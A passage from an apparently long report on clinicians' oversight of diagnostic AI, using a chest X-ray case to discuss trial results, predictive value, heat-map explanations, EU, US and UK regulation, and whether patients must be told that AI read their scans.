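| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 44 trials, from Zhou | 36.7% | Not possible | 44.7% |
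| Score for reasoning about written cases | Goh and colleagues, from Sánchez | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Correct answers to questions on skin disease | Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Correct diagnoses of rare diseases | Chen and colleagues | 28.0% (with internet search) | Not tested on these cases | 49.4% |

AI helped doctors in every row, though barely in Goh and colleagues' trial. In the two rows with results for AI alone, it did better than the doctors using it. In the g-AMIE study, the AI's diagnoses were also better before doctors edited them. When the relevant facts are already written down, or a patient can supply them by answering questions, current AI diagnoses more accurately than most doctors, and a doctor's review is more likely to lower its accuracy than raise it.

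The gap is probably wider now than in these trials, because newer models outperform the ones used there. GPT-5 with access to sources got 93.0% right on the larger set of questions from which Chanda and colleagues drew theirs. Doctors using CORA corrected a third of its errors but overruled 10% of its correct answers. If they corrected the same share of errors from a model as accurate as GPT-5, their review would do more harm than good once they overruled more than about 2.5% of its correct answers.

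A written case, however, contains facts that somebody has already found. AI Consult could not put a stethoscope to the infant's chest, and no software in these studies could steer a colonoscope or feel a lump. Doctors and nurses still have to collect much of the evidence for a diagnosis, and if they examine a patient carelessly, the model will reason well from the wrong facts.

Chest X-rays like that of the patient with the persistent cough fall between these cases. The software can analyse the whole image, as in breast screening, but it has to check for more than one disease. MASAI's results are encouraging for radiologists who work with AI, but the trial also used the software to decide which images got a second reader. It did not test how busy radiologists respond when software marks an image as normal. To learn whether their review is worthwhile, an NHS trust would need to take the X-rays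 that the software marked as normal and count both the cancers radiologists find and the healthy patients they send for CT scans.

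## What clinicians need to know and be able to do

Clinicians oversee diagnostic software effectively when they can notice its mistakes and keep them from reaching the patient. If a clinician signs the report but had no real chance of reaching a different conclusion, the oversight is only nominal. The signature looks the same in both cases, so a hospital can have nominal oversight for years without realising it. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that a "human in the loop" may be responsible in name for a decision the system has already settled.

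### Five conditions for effective oversight

Effective oversight requires information, time, competence, authority to disagree without penalty, and feedback on outcomes. The software has marked the chest X-ray of the patient with the persistent cough as normal. If that is wrong, the lack of any one of these five requirements could stop the radiologist from correcting it.

When the software marks a scan "normal", the radiologist needs to know what that means. It could mean that the software found no sign of any disease, or only that it found no lump. If the software looks only for lumps, the mark has no bearing on tuberculosis, which also causes a persistent cough. The radiologist also needs information about the patient. A referral form that reads "cough" is much less useful than one that reads "cough for three months, heavy smoker, losing weight".

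A hospital can easily record how long radiologists spend on the X-rays that software marks as normal. If they usually spend ten seconds, they are probably just confirming the mark. Hospitals buy the software partly to get through more X-rays, so a manager who sees that most "normal" marks are right may ask why radiologists still spend so long on those X-rays.

In Chanda and colleagues' study of skin disease, doctors caught the AI's errors only when they had chosen the right answer before seeing the AI's. Radiologists might therefore do better if the software hid its mark until they had recorded a first impression. The study did not test this, since all the doctors answered first. Recording an impression first would also take longer, and hiding the mark would work badly where the software sorts the queue, because a radiologist can guess that an X-ray near the bottom has a low score.

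Radiologists need to be able to read X-rays without AI, a skill they could lose by relying on it. They also need practice at disagreeing with the particular tool they use, because even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with mammograms. A hospital could train them on old X-rays that include cancers the tool missed. It could also add a few of these to the normal queue, as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to check that screeners are paying attention. The hospital could then measure how many of the tool's errors radiologists catch, which it can't do by counting their signatures.

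A radiologist always has the formal authority to reject the software's mark, but agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing means typing a justification, using up a CT slot and perhaps appearing on a manager's list of doctors who order too many scans. A hospital can make both choices equally easy to record, but it should still check how the disagreements turn out, because the overseeing doctors in Google's g-AMIE study worsened more diagnoses than they improved. Radiologists need to know if they are often wrong to overrule the software, and those who are usually right should be able to overrule it as often as necessary.

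Hospitals probably neglect feedback more often than any other condition, and the feedback that radiologists do get is lopsided. If a radiologist overrules the "normal" mark and the CT scan finds nothing, the result comes back within days or weeks. If the radiologist wrongly agrees with the mark, the cancer may not be found for months, perhaps at another hospital, and nobody may tell the radiologist. A radiologist who learns only from the results that come back will conclude that disagreeing with the software is usually a mistake. To correct this, the hospital has to trace patients whose X-rays the software and the radiologist both marked normal, find out who later had cancer, and send those X-rays back to the radiologists who read them.

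A hospital that cannot afford all this might do better to have clinicians review fewer X-rays thoroughly, such as those of patients whose symptoms make cancer likely. Leaving the rest to AI alone would require the kind of evidence that justified autonomous eye screening, and the hospital would have to answer openly for the results. That evidence does not yet exist for chest X-rays in general, but having a clinician look at each one for ten seconds does not provide it either.

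### What clinicians should be told about a tool

The table lists the information a clinician needs about a diagnostic tool, with invented examples for software that reads chest X-rays. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears.

| Information | Invented example | What a clinician might do differently |
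|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Finds lumps in adults' lungs; does not look for tuberculosis | Disregard a "normal" mark when tuberculosis is the worry |
| Populations on which it was tested | Patients at three city hospitals, few of them over 80 | Rely on it less for a patient of 90 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Flags 90% of cancers and clears 90% of patients without cancer | Work out how far a "normal" mark should reassure |
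| Predictive value at local disease rates | One flagged patient in 12 has cancer | Decide how quickly to arrange a CT scan, and how to describe the result to the patient |
| Known failures | Often misses tumours behind the heart | Check that area with particular care |
| Confidence | The score was just below the level that counts as suspicious | Compare the X-ray with an older one before signing it off |
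| Version changes | Last month's update flags fewer X-rays | Stop relying on experience with the old version |
| Local monitoring | The tool has missed several cancers on images from the new scanner | Read that scanner's images without it |

Clinicians cannot discover most of this for themselves. JCOTS's *Limited Study*, prepared for a commission of Virginia's legislature, warns that users may depend heavily on developers for information about accuracy. A program can be less accurate in other places than its developer reports. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program made by the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the program on the records of more than 27,000 patients at one Michigan hospital system. The program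 missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it set off alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. A doctor there who knew this would not assume a feverish patient was safe because there was no alert.

Good average performance can also hide failures in the patients who matter most. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) examined software that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays. Most of the patients with a collapsed lung in the test images already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The software did much worse on patients without a drain, who still needed a diagnosis. A radiologist who saw only the overall sensitivity would not have known this.

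Clinicians need to interpret confidence scores with care. A score of 80% means an 80% chance of disease only if the software is well calibrated, which means that about 80 of every 100 X-rays with that score turn out to show the disease. Software that is well calibrated in a specialist hospital can be badly calibrated in general practice, where fewer patients are ill.

Even accurate information about an AI product goes out of date. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that Lawrence Tallon, head of Britain's medicines and devices regulator, told the BBC that AI products "learn, they adapt, they drift" after authorisation. Much software stays fixed between updates, but its accuracy can still change when a hospital replaces a scanner or starts serving a different population. The developer can announce an update, but only the hospital is likely to notice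 a problem with its own scanner. Digital Health's *We need to ensure that AI in healthcare is safe* similarly says that suppliers should report safety problems quickly and maintain the model, while hospitals and clinicians need clear processes for checking quality in use.

A radiologist with a long queue won't consult a forty-page manual. Showing the AI tool's intended use and known failures on the screen beside the image would help more, as would announcing version changes before the radiologist opens the first X-ray of the day.

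### The same result at 1% and 10% prevalence

The meaning of a positive result depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. Clinicians cannot work out prevalence from a tool's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose software for detecting lung cancer has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. One hospital uses it on 1,000 people with few symptoms, of whom 1% have lung cancer. Another uses it on 1,000 patients whom GPs already suspect of having cancer, and 10% of them do.

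| | 1% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 10 | 100 |
| Patients with cancer whom the software flags | 9 | 90 |
| Patients without cancer whom the software flags | 99 | 90 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has cancer | 9 in 108, or 8.3% | 90 in 180, or 50% |
| Patients with cancer whom the software marks as normal | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a patient marked as normal has cancer | 1 in 892, or 0.1% | 10 in 820, or 1.2% |

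The chance that a flagged patient has the disease is called the positive predictive value. If *p* is the prevalence, it equals

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

A doctor in the first hospital can truthfully tell a flagged patient that the result is probably a false alarm but needs checking. Saying this in the second hospital would be misleading, because a flagged patient there is as likely as not to have cancer. A "normal" result is also less reassuring in the second hospital, where about one in 82 patients marked normal has cancer.

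An overall accuracy figure can conceal all of this. At 1% prevalence, software that marked every X-ray as normal would be 99% accurate but would find no cancers. The Association of Optometrists' *Our response to the Government consultation on the pro innovation approach* (2023), submitted to the British government, similarly calls a simple "99%" accuracy meaningless without its context.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both hospitals, and they may not be. Patients with few symptoms tend to have smaller tumours, which are harder to detect. The same reasoning still applies to an individual patient. If the patient with the cough is a heavy smoker who has begun to cough up blood, the chance of cancer was high before the X-ray, and after a "normal" mark it is still higher than it would be for a young non-smoker. The GP often knows these facts, so it would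 help if the report included not only the word "normal" but also how many cancers this kind of X-ray misses when software and a radiologist read it together.

### What an explanation can and cannot do

Some software gives an explanation along with its output. For an X-ray this is often a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the score. Language models can generate a written explanation, sometimes with citations.

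A heat map can expose some of the AI's mistakes. If the colour falls on a pacemaker, or on the letter that marks the patient's left side, the radiologist has a good reason to ignore the score. The map can also draw attention to a faint shadow that deserves a second look.

A heat map cannot show that the software's score is right. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) points out that a heat map shows which part of an image affected the result, but not what in that part affected it. A coloured patch over the lung might reflect a tumour or a flaw in the image, and the radiologist is likely to assume that the software responded to whatever a radiologist would have noticed. A heat map is even less useful for the coughing patient's X-ray, because "normal" is a judgement about the whole image and there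 may be no spot to colour.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians reject wrong advice from AI. The researchers recruited 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Each read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. For some cases, they also saw an AI's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of these predictions, for example so that the AI diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were old.

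Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Good predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps should have made the biased predictions easier to spot, because they could highlight parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

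Citations may do more harm than heat maps. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study usually gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the AI's wrong one. Both studies used written cases, and neither rules out better kinds of explanation. But hospitals currently have little reason to expect explanations to protect patients from wrong outputs.

Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, argued that clinicians cannot reasonably be considered accountable for a "black box" algorithm's prediction if they cannot fully understand and explain how the algorithm reaches it. If this means that clinicians should not use such software, it sets a stricter standard than medicine usually does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London replied to similar demands by pointing out that doctors prescribed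 aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He thought they were right to, because they had evidence that it was effective. On this view, radiologists can be accountable for relying on software whose calculations they cannot trace, as long as they know how well it performs on patients like the one they are diagnosing.

London's comparison is persuasive, but it depends on someone having done the tests. It also fits aspirin better than software that may change after an update. Explanations are probably most valuable to the people who do those tests. An engineer who compares thousands of heat maps may discover that the software responds to chest drains, which a radiologist looking at one image is unlikely to work out.

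### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the most detailed duties towards people who use medical AI, though most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, which normally includes software that reads X-rays. Developers of high-risk systems will have to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of patients. They will also have to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it.

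Hospitals will also have to follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover most of the conditions for effective oversight in general terms, but they leave out time unless "support" includes it. The Act sets no minimum length for a review, so a hospital could train its radiologists well, confirm their authority in writing and still give them ten seconds for each X-ray.

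An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed these duties. They will now apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU time to publish technical standards for developers. Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the EU also had too few bodies to assess the products. The boundaries of the high-risk category are still under discussion. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the trade group MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty over devices that combine AI with ordinary programmed rules.

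The duty to promote AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, has applied since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Hospitals previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, and Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the law requires no specific outcome. A hospital could probably comply with a training course that leaves some radiologists unable to explain predictive value. The stricter requirement for competent overseers remains, but hospitals using AI in medical devices will not have to meet it until 2028. Until then, European radiologists must depend mainly on the EU's separate medical device rules, which already require manufacturers to supply instructions for use and monitor their products after sale.

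American rules depend on the type of software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates programs that analyse medical images. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to clinicians, provided it doesn't analyse images and lets the clinician independently review the basis for what it recommends. Some software with clinical uses therefore falls outside the FDA's oversight, as the Minnesota Medical Association's AI task force (2026) points out.

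The exemption relies on the clinician to do some of the checking that a regulator would otherwise do. That is reasonable for a program that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can check its advice against the guideline. It is much less safe for a language model that produces convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis, because explanations have done little to help doctors reject bad advice.

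Since January 2025, a second American rule has required companies that sell certified patient-record systems to give users a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use, training data, test results and update schedule. This is close to the list a clinician needs. However, in December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation. American hospitals would be wise to write the same list into their contracts, so that their doctors still receive the information if the rule is dropped.

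### The UK's National Commission

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its report, *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), appeared on 10 September 2026 and contains 44 recommendations. More than 12,000 people contributed evidence, according to the government's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

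The Commission thought the existing rules suit products that stay the same after approval. It recommended staged authorisation, in which a new model would first work under close supervision and strict limits, then receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use.

The comparison with learner drivers is useful, but it also shows what could go wrong. A driving instructor watches one learner at a time and often has a second brake pedal. A radiologist who supervises a new model while clearing a long queue has neither advantage, so the scheme will protect patients only where hospitals provide proper conditions for oversight. The Commission seems to have had this in mind. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that early use could happen in partnership with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.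 This would make the trials safer, but patients at less well-equipped hospitals would wait longer for tools that work.

The Commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said in the government's announcement that this would give doctors confidence to use AI tools. Manufacturers would have processes for reporting any decline in performance, and those that broke the law could face fines. Clinicians would have to report problems too. They can already do so through the Yellow Card scheme, which lets anyone in Britain report a suspected problem with a medicine or device, including AI devices, but Browne Jacobson note that many clinicians don't know this. If a radiologist corrects an AI tool's missed tumour without reporting it, the same fault could affect other patients.

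Manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would share responsibility. Contracts would set out which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls, so that frontline staff do not carry "the full weight" of what happens after a product is installed. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports the underlying principle that nobody should be responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. In the chest X-ray example, this means a radiologist should not have to answer for an update nobody mentioned or a threshold only the developer can change.

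When responsibility is shared, each party can assume that another is keeping watch. A contract helps only if it names someone for each job, such as the manager who checks every month how many cancers the software missed. The Commission also recommended that healthcare providers train their staff to use AI, and that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Britain's health safety investigators, HSSIB, welcomed the recommendation on human factors in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Better design could, for example, stop a reassuring green tick from appearing before the radiologist has looked at the image.

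On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Acceptance did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) sets out the timetable. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers can plan software changes and have them approved in advance. By spring 2027 it intends to consult on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it, and to publish a full plan to carry out the recommendations. A working group will clarify who is responsible for what, and the health department and NHS England will develop a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready.

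Many hospitals already use AI on chest X-rays or soon will, so they cannot wait for all this. A trust that signs a contract this winter can still require the supplier to disclose known failures and give notice of updates. It can also set aside time for review and trace the patients whose cancers were missed. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, said in the government's announcement that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely. The NHS wants the software partly because it is short of radiologists, but that shortage also makes effective oversight harder.

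## Whether patients must be told, and what they must be told

The GP told the patient with the persistent cough that the X-ray was normal, but not that software had marked it as normal before a radiologist looked at it. Whether someone should have mentioned the software depends partly on what "telling" means, because the word can mean four different things.

### Four ways of informing a patient

A hospital that uses AI to help read chest X-rays could provide public information about it, such as a page on its website, which is open to everyone but which most patients never read. It could notify a patient by adding a line to their letter saying that software helped to read their X-ray, without asking their permission. It could seek informed consent by describing the software's risks and the alternatives before the X-ray, asking whether the patient agrees, and doing without the software if the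 answer is no. Finally, the GP could explain what a "normal" result rules out, how often such X-rays miss a cancer, and what to do if the patient's cough continues.

A hospital can do any one of these without the others, but it misleads patients if it presents one as another. A web page about the software does not show that patients agreed to its use. A patient who signs a form has not consented to the software if the hospital would have used it anyway. A patient who is told only that "AI was used" still doesn't know whether to worry about their symptoms. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* therefore recommends that notices describe what AI is doing in a patient's care, rather than only state that the hospital uses it.

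Explanation is the duty that writers most often treat as part of consent. Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, argues that patients cannot choose autonomously unless somebody helps them understand the reasoning behind AI-supported decisions. She quotes Mittelstadt's worry that the duty to explain a diagnosis would seem to pass from the doctor to the AI system or its manufacturer. That would be a bad result, but it is avoidable. The coughing patient needs to hear that the X-ray shows nothing to account for the cough, that X-rays miss some small tumours, and that anyone still coughing in three weeks should come back. A GP can give this clinical explanation without knowing how a neural network computes a score.

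### The legal test of material information

American courts began to hold doctors liable for failing to tell patients about the risks of treatment only in the early 1960s. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1972. A young man with back pain was left paralysed after an operation on his spine. According to *Informed Consent and Its Implications* (1975), his mother asked whether the operation was serious, and the surgeon, Dr Spence, replied, "Not any more than any other operation." Spence later testified that about 1% of such operations could be expected to cause paralysis.

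The court held that doctors' customs could not determine what patients should be told. Under its test, doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding whether to go ahead. Cohen (2020) explains in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that only about half of American states use this test. The others ask what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed, and some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. A patient who sues must also show that the undisclosed risk came about and that they, or a prudent person in their place, would have refused if they had known of it.

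British law reached a similar position in 2015. Nadine Montgomery's baby was born with serious disabilities after complications during delivery. According to Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, her doctor had not told her about a 9% to 10% risk of a serious complication, because most women told of it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. Courts no longer use the *Bolam* test, which defers to responsible medical opinion, to decide which risks a patient should hear about.

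Under the Supreme Court's definition, quoted in MDDUS's *A reasonable patient*, a risk is material if it would matter to a reasonable person, as in *Canterbury*, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that it would matter to this particular patient. The second part is important for AI because patients differ so much in what they want to know. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he never asks about, while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced his doctor's opinion.

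In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the duty to discuss alternatives. A doctor need not mention a treatment they consider unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view. A patient who complained that nobody had offered a reading without software would therefore have to show that no responsible body of medical opinion would have considered that option unreasonable.

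### Applying the test to the chest X-ray

*Canterbury* and *Montgomery* both concerned the risks of something about to happen to the patient's body, whereas software that reads an X-ray does nothing to the body. The coughing patient's first decision is whether to have the X-ray, and few people would refuse one because software will help read it.

When the result arrives, the patient can accept the reassurance, ask about a CT scan, or go home and come back if the cough persists. The chance that a "normal" X-ray has missed a cancer bears on this decision. In the earlier invented example in which 10% of patients had cancer, about one in 82 of those whom the software marked as normal had it. That is slightly more than the 1% risk of paralysis that Dr Spence should have disclosed. A court might not treat the two risks alike, since one comes from the operation and the other from the disease. But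 a reasonable patient would surely want to know the chance of a missed cancer, just as they would if a radiologist had read the X-ray unaided. The General Medical Council already expects British doctors to tell patients about uncertainty in a diagnosis and about options for further investigation.

So the remaining risk of cancer is material, while the use of AI is usually material only if it changes or conceals that risk. This could happen if nobody had tested the software on patients like this one, or if the radiologist had merely confirmed the software's mark. The use of AI could also be material if the patient had told the GP that they distrusted it, because the doctor would then know that it was significant to them.

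It is harder to say what patients must be told when the radiologist and the software disagree. Cohen asks whether a doctor who overrules an AI system must tell the patient. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) answer in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* that patients expect doctors to weigh conflicting evidence and do not need an account of each conflict. That seems right when the radiologist has resolved the disagreement. But if the software flags a shadow that the radiologist thinks is probably a blood vessel, without being sure, the diagnosis itself is uncertain, and a patient deciding whether to have a CT scan should know that.

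Few patients would win a claim on any of these grounds. The coughing patient would have to prove that they would have insisted on another test if they had known about the software, that they would have got the test, and that it would have changed the outcome. If the radiologist was careless, a claim over the reading itself would be simpler. Consent law therefore gives patients little practical protection here, whatever doctors ought to tell them.

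### The case for telling patients

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a *Michigan Law Review* note, Rodriguez (2026) makes the legal case for disclosure. A patient might hear from a trusted doctor that an MRI scan shows no tumour, then discover weeks later that an algorithm the doctor never mentioned had ruled out cancer. Rodriguez argues that consent law assumes every diagnosis is made by a person who could, in principle, give reasons for it. If software made the judgment without the patient's knowledge, the patient agreed to something other than what took place.

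Rodriguez builds on cases in which courts have treated patients as entitled to know who the decision-maker is and what role they have. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), which Cohen describes, a man said he had asked for a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones. Two of the urologist's partners operated while that urologist was off duty. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. Rodriguez extends this reasoning to software that sorts a radiologist's worklist, flags suspected abnormalities and shapes the radiologist's first impression.

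The proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would require doctors to tell patients about AI once it is more than a background tool and plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Doctors would not have to explain how the software works. The rule would not give patients a veto over the use of AI or a right to a diagnosis without it.

These limits make the rule practical, but they are hard to reconcile with its legal basis. Under *Canterbury*, information is material because it could change a patient's decision, and this rule gives the patient no decision to make about the AI. Rodriguez can answer that the patient still has other choices, such as asking who checked the scan, seeking a second opinion or returning sooner if symptoms continue.

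Apart from consent, patients need to know that software was used so that they can act if it fails. If the coughing patient turns out to have cancer and doesn't know that software read the X-ray, they cannot report a fault in it, ask the hospital how often it fails, or consider a claim against the company that made it. They may also blame the wrong person. Patients rarely know enough to ask. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which only 16% of American adults said that their doctors or other providers had ever used AI in their care.

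*Race in the Machine*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues for telling patients on grounds of racial justice. Medical AI probably encodes the unequal care that people of colour have received for centuries, so it would be unjust to decide that they need not know when AI manages their health. Cohen agrees that bias is a serious problem but thinks consent law is unlikely to solve it, because an ordinary doctor cannot detect the bias and patients cannot easily interpret it. A regulator can do more. A hospital that knows its software misses more cancers in black patients should stop relying on it for them, and warning them would not excuse its continued use. But if a doctor learns of such a fault after the software has read a patient's X-ray, that patient should be told and offered another reading.

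### Hatherley's and Cohen's objections

Joshua Hatherley, who argued that patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it, also argues that doctors do no wrong if they use it without telling patients. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, accepts that disclosure might sometimes be the better course, but considers four arguments for a duty to disclose and rejects them all. He limits his claim to software that supports a doctor's decision and does not keep learning after its release.

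The first argument for disclosure is that AI carries risks. Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix, restrict or stop using unreliable software. In his view, asking patients to accept the danger shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could remove the danger. He adds that doctors are not expected to disclose their own unconscious biases, so it is inconsistent to demand that they disclose the software's. He is right about unsafe software, but even good software misses some cancers, just as well-tested drugs have side effects, and doctors do tell patients about side effects. The comparison supports telling the coughing patient how often readings of such X-rays are wrong, though not necessarily that AI helped to read them.

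The second argument is that patients have a right to refuse AI, which they can exercise only if they know about the AI. Hatherley thinks this supposed right is too broad, because it rests on a right to act on any rational concern about the future of society, and patients have such concerns about many features of health care that they cannot refuse.

The third argument for telling patients is that many would change their decisions if they knew. Hatherley points out that in a homophobic society many patients might change their decisions if they learned that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would still have no duty to tell them. He also thinks that a reasonable patient would not avoid an accurate algorithm. His example shows that patients' preferences alone cannot create a duty, but the comparison with AI is poor because a doctor's sexuality has no bearing on the diagnosis and the software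 does. A patient may also have good reason to ask how carefully somebody checked the AI's suggestions, since wrong ones misled even very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

The fourth argument is that software has built-in values that the patient may not share. DreaMed Advisor Pro, for example, recommends insulin doses aimed at controlling blood sugar, while some people with diabetes care more about avoiding dangerously low levels. Hatherley answers that a doctor who knows this can discuss it with the patient, and that textbooks contain values too. This answer works for a diabetes specialist who uses the program every day, but less well for a GP who receives a normal X-ray report and does not know how the developer balanced missed cancers against false alarms.

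Hatherley also fears that disclosure could harm patients by letting hospitals and developers avoid blame on the grounds that the patient knew. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, similarly want to separate respect for patients' choices from the duties to benefit them and to treat them fairly. The danger is real, but the law could deal with it without keeping patients ignorant, by providing that a notice about AI never reduces anyone's liability.

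Cohen asks only what American law already requires, and his conclusion is narrower: doctors will not generally be liable for failing to mention AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, took much the same view five years later in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), but noted that there was little case law. Cohen thinks a claim is more plausible if the patient asks and the doctor lies, if the software is opaque or plays an outsized part in the decision, if it is involved in surgery, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care.

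The point about money rests on cases about conflicts of interest. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without saying that he meant to develop a cell line from it. California's Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect their judgment. A public hospital that buys software to clear its queue doesn't have this kind of conflict, since a shorter queue is good for patients. It would be closer to a conflict if it set the software to flag fewer X-rays because it was short of CT slots. Patients should then know that a shortage had affected their result.

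Cohen also explains why doctors should not disclose everything. Patients don't care about a great many of the details, and a patient who has to read them all may miss the one risk that matters. A vague line in a consent form about "supervised and unsupervised machine learning" would protect the hospital without informing patients.

### Textbooks, laboratory machines and colleagues

Doctors do not tell patients which textbooks shaped their advice. Cohen points out that they also don't disclose the influence of half-remembered lectures, journal articles or their last thirty patients, and both he and Hatherley ask why AI should be different. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* reports that one focus group participant asked whether a surgeon should seek permission for each type of suture, or whether a doctor on call at night should confess to looking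 something up.

Stein and colleagues reply that AI tools are hard to explain, that the evidence of their benefit is inconsistent, that they usually prompt an action instead of supplying information, and that hospitals push them on doctors who did not ask for them. Most of these points also apply to older tools. Doctors cannot explain exactly how a CT scanner works, as Stein and colleagues point out, and computer alerts have interrupted doctors with unrequested advice for decades. Weak evidence of benefit is a reason to test a tool before using it rather than to warn patients about it.

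A better distinction, though still not a sufficient one, is that a textbook makes general statements the doctor has to apply, while diagnostic software produces a conclusion about this patient. Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) likewise distinguishes collaborating with an AI model from consulting an article. But Michelle Mello and her colleagues, whose work is described in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), observe that doctors seldom mention the software that reads electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). That software also produces a conclusion about the individual patient, yet hardly anyone thinks doctors are being deceitful when they don't mention it.

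Not telling the patient is acceptable because a competent doctor also reads the tracing. The comparison with colleagues supports this. A GP who informally asks a colleague's opinion and then makes up their own mind need not mention it. But if the GP sends the patient's X-ray to a radiologist and adopts the conclusion, the radiologist's name goes on the report. Cohen imagines a patient who goes to see a famous diagnostician and unknowingly gets a junior colleague's diagnosis. Even if the junior was competent, this seems wrong because the patient is mistaken about whose judgment they are relying on.

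Laboratory machines also fit this pattern. Nobody tells patients that a machine counted their blood cells, but patients know that their blood went to a laboratory and do not assume that the GP counted the cells. But many patients do assume that a doctor judged their X-ray, and ministers in England have promised them that a doctor will.

The objection therefore works against a rule that doctors must disclose all software, but not against Rodriguez's rule, which applies only to meaningful participants. It also helps define that vague phrase. AI is a meaningful participant when the clinician adopts its conclusion without reaching one independently, or when its output probably changed the clinician's mind. The analogy with the substitute surgeon also needs adjusting, because an NHS patient has not chosen a particular radiologist, so the hospital breaks no promise by giving the X-ray to another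 one. But the hospital does mislead the patient if it lets them think that a radiologist judged the X-ray when one merely approved the software's mark.

### Consent for governance

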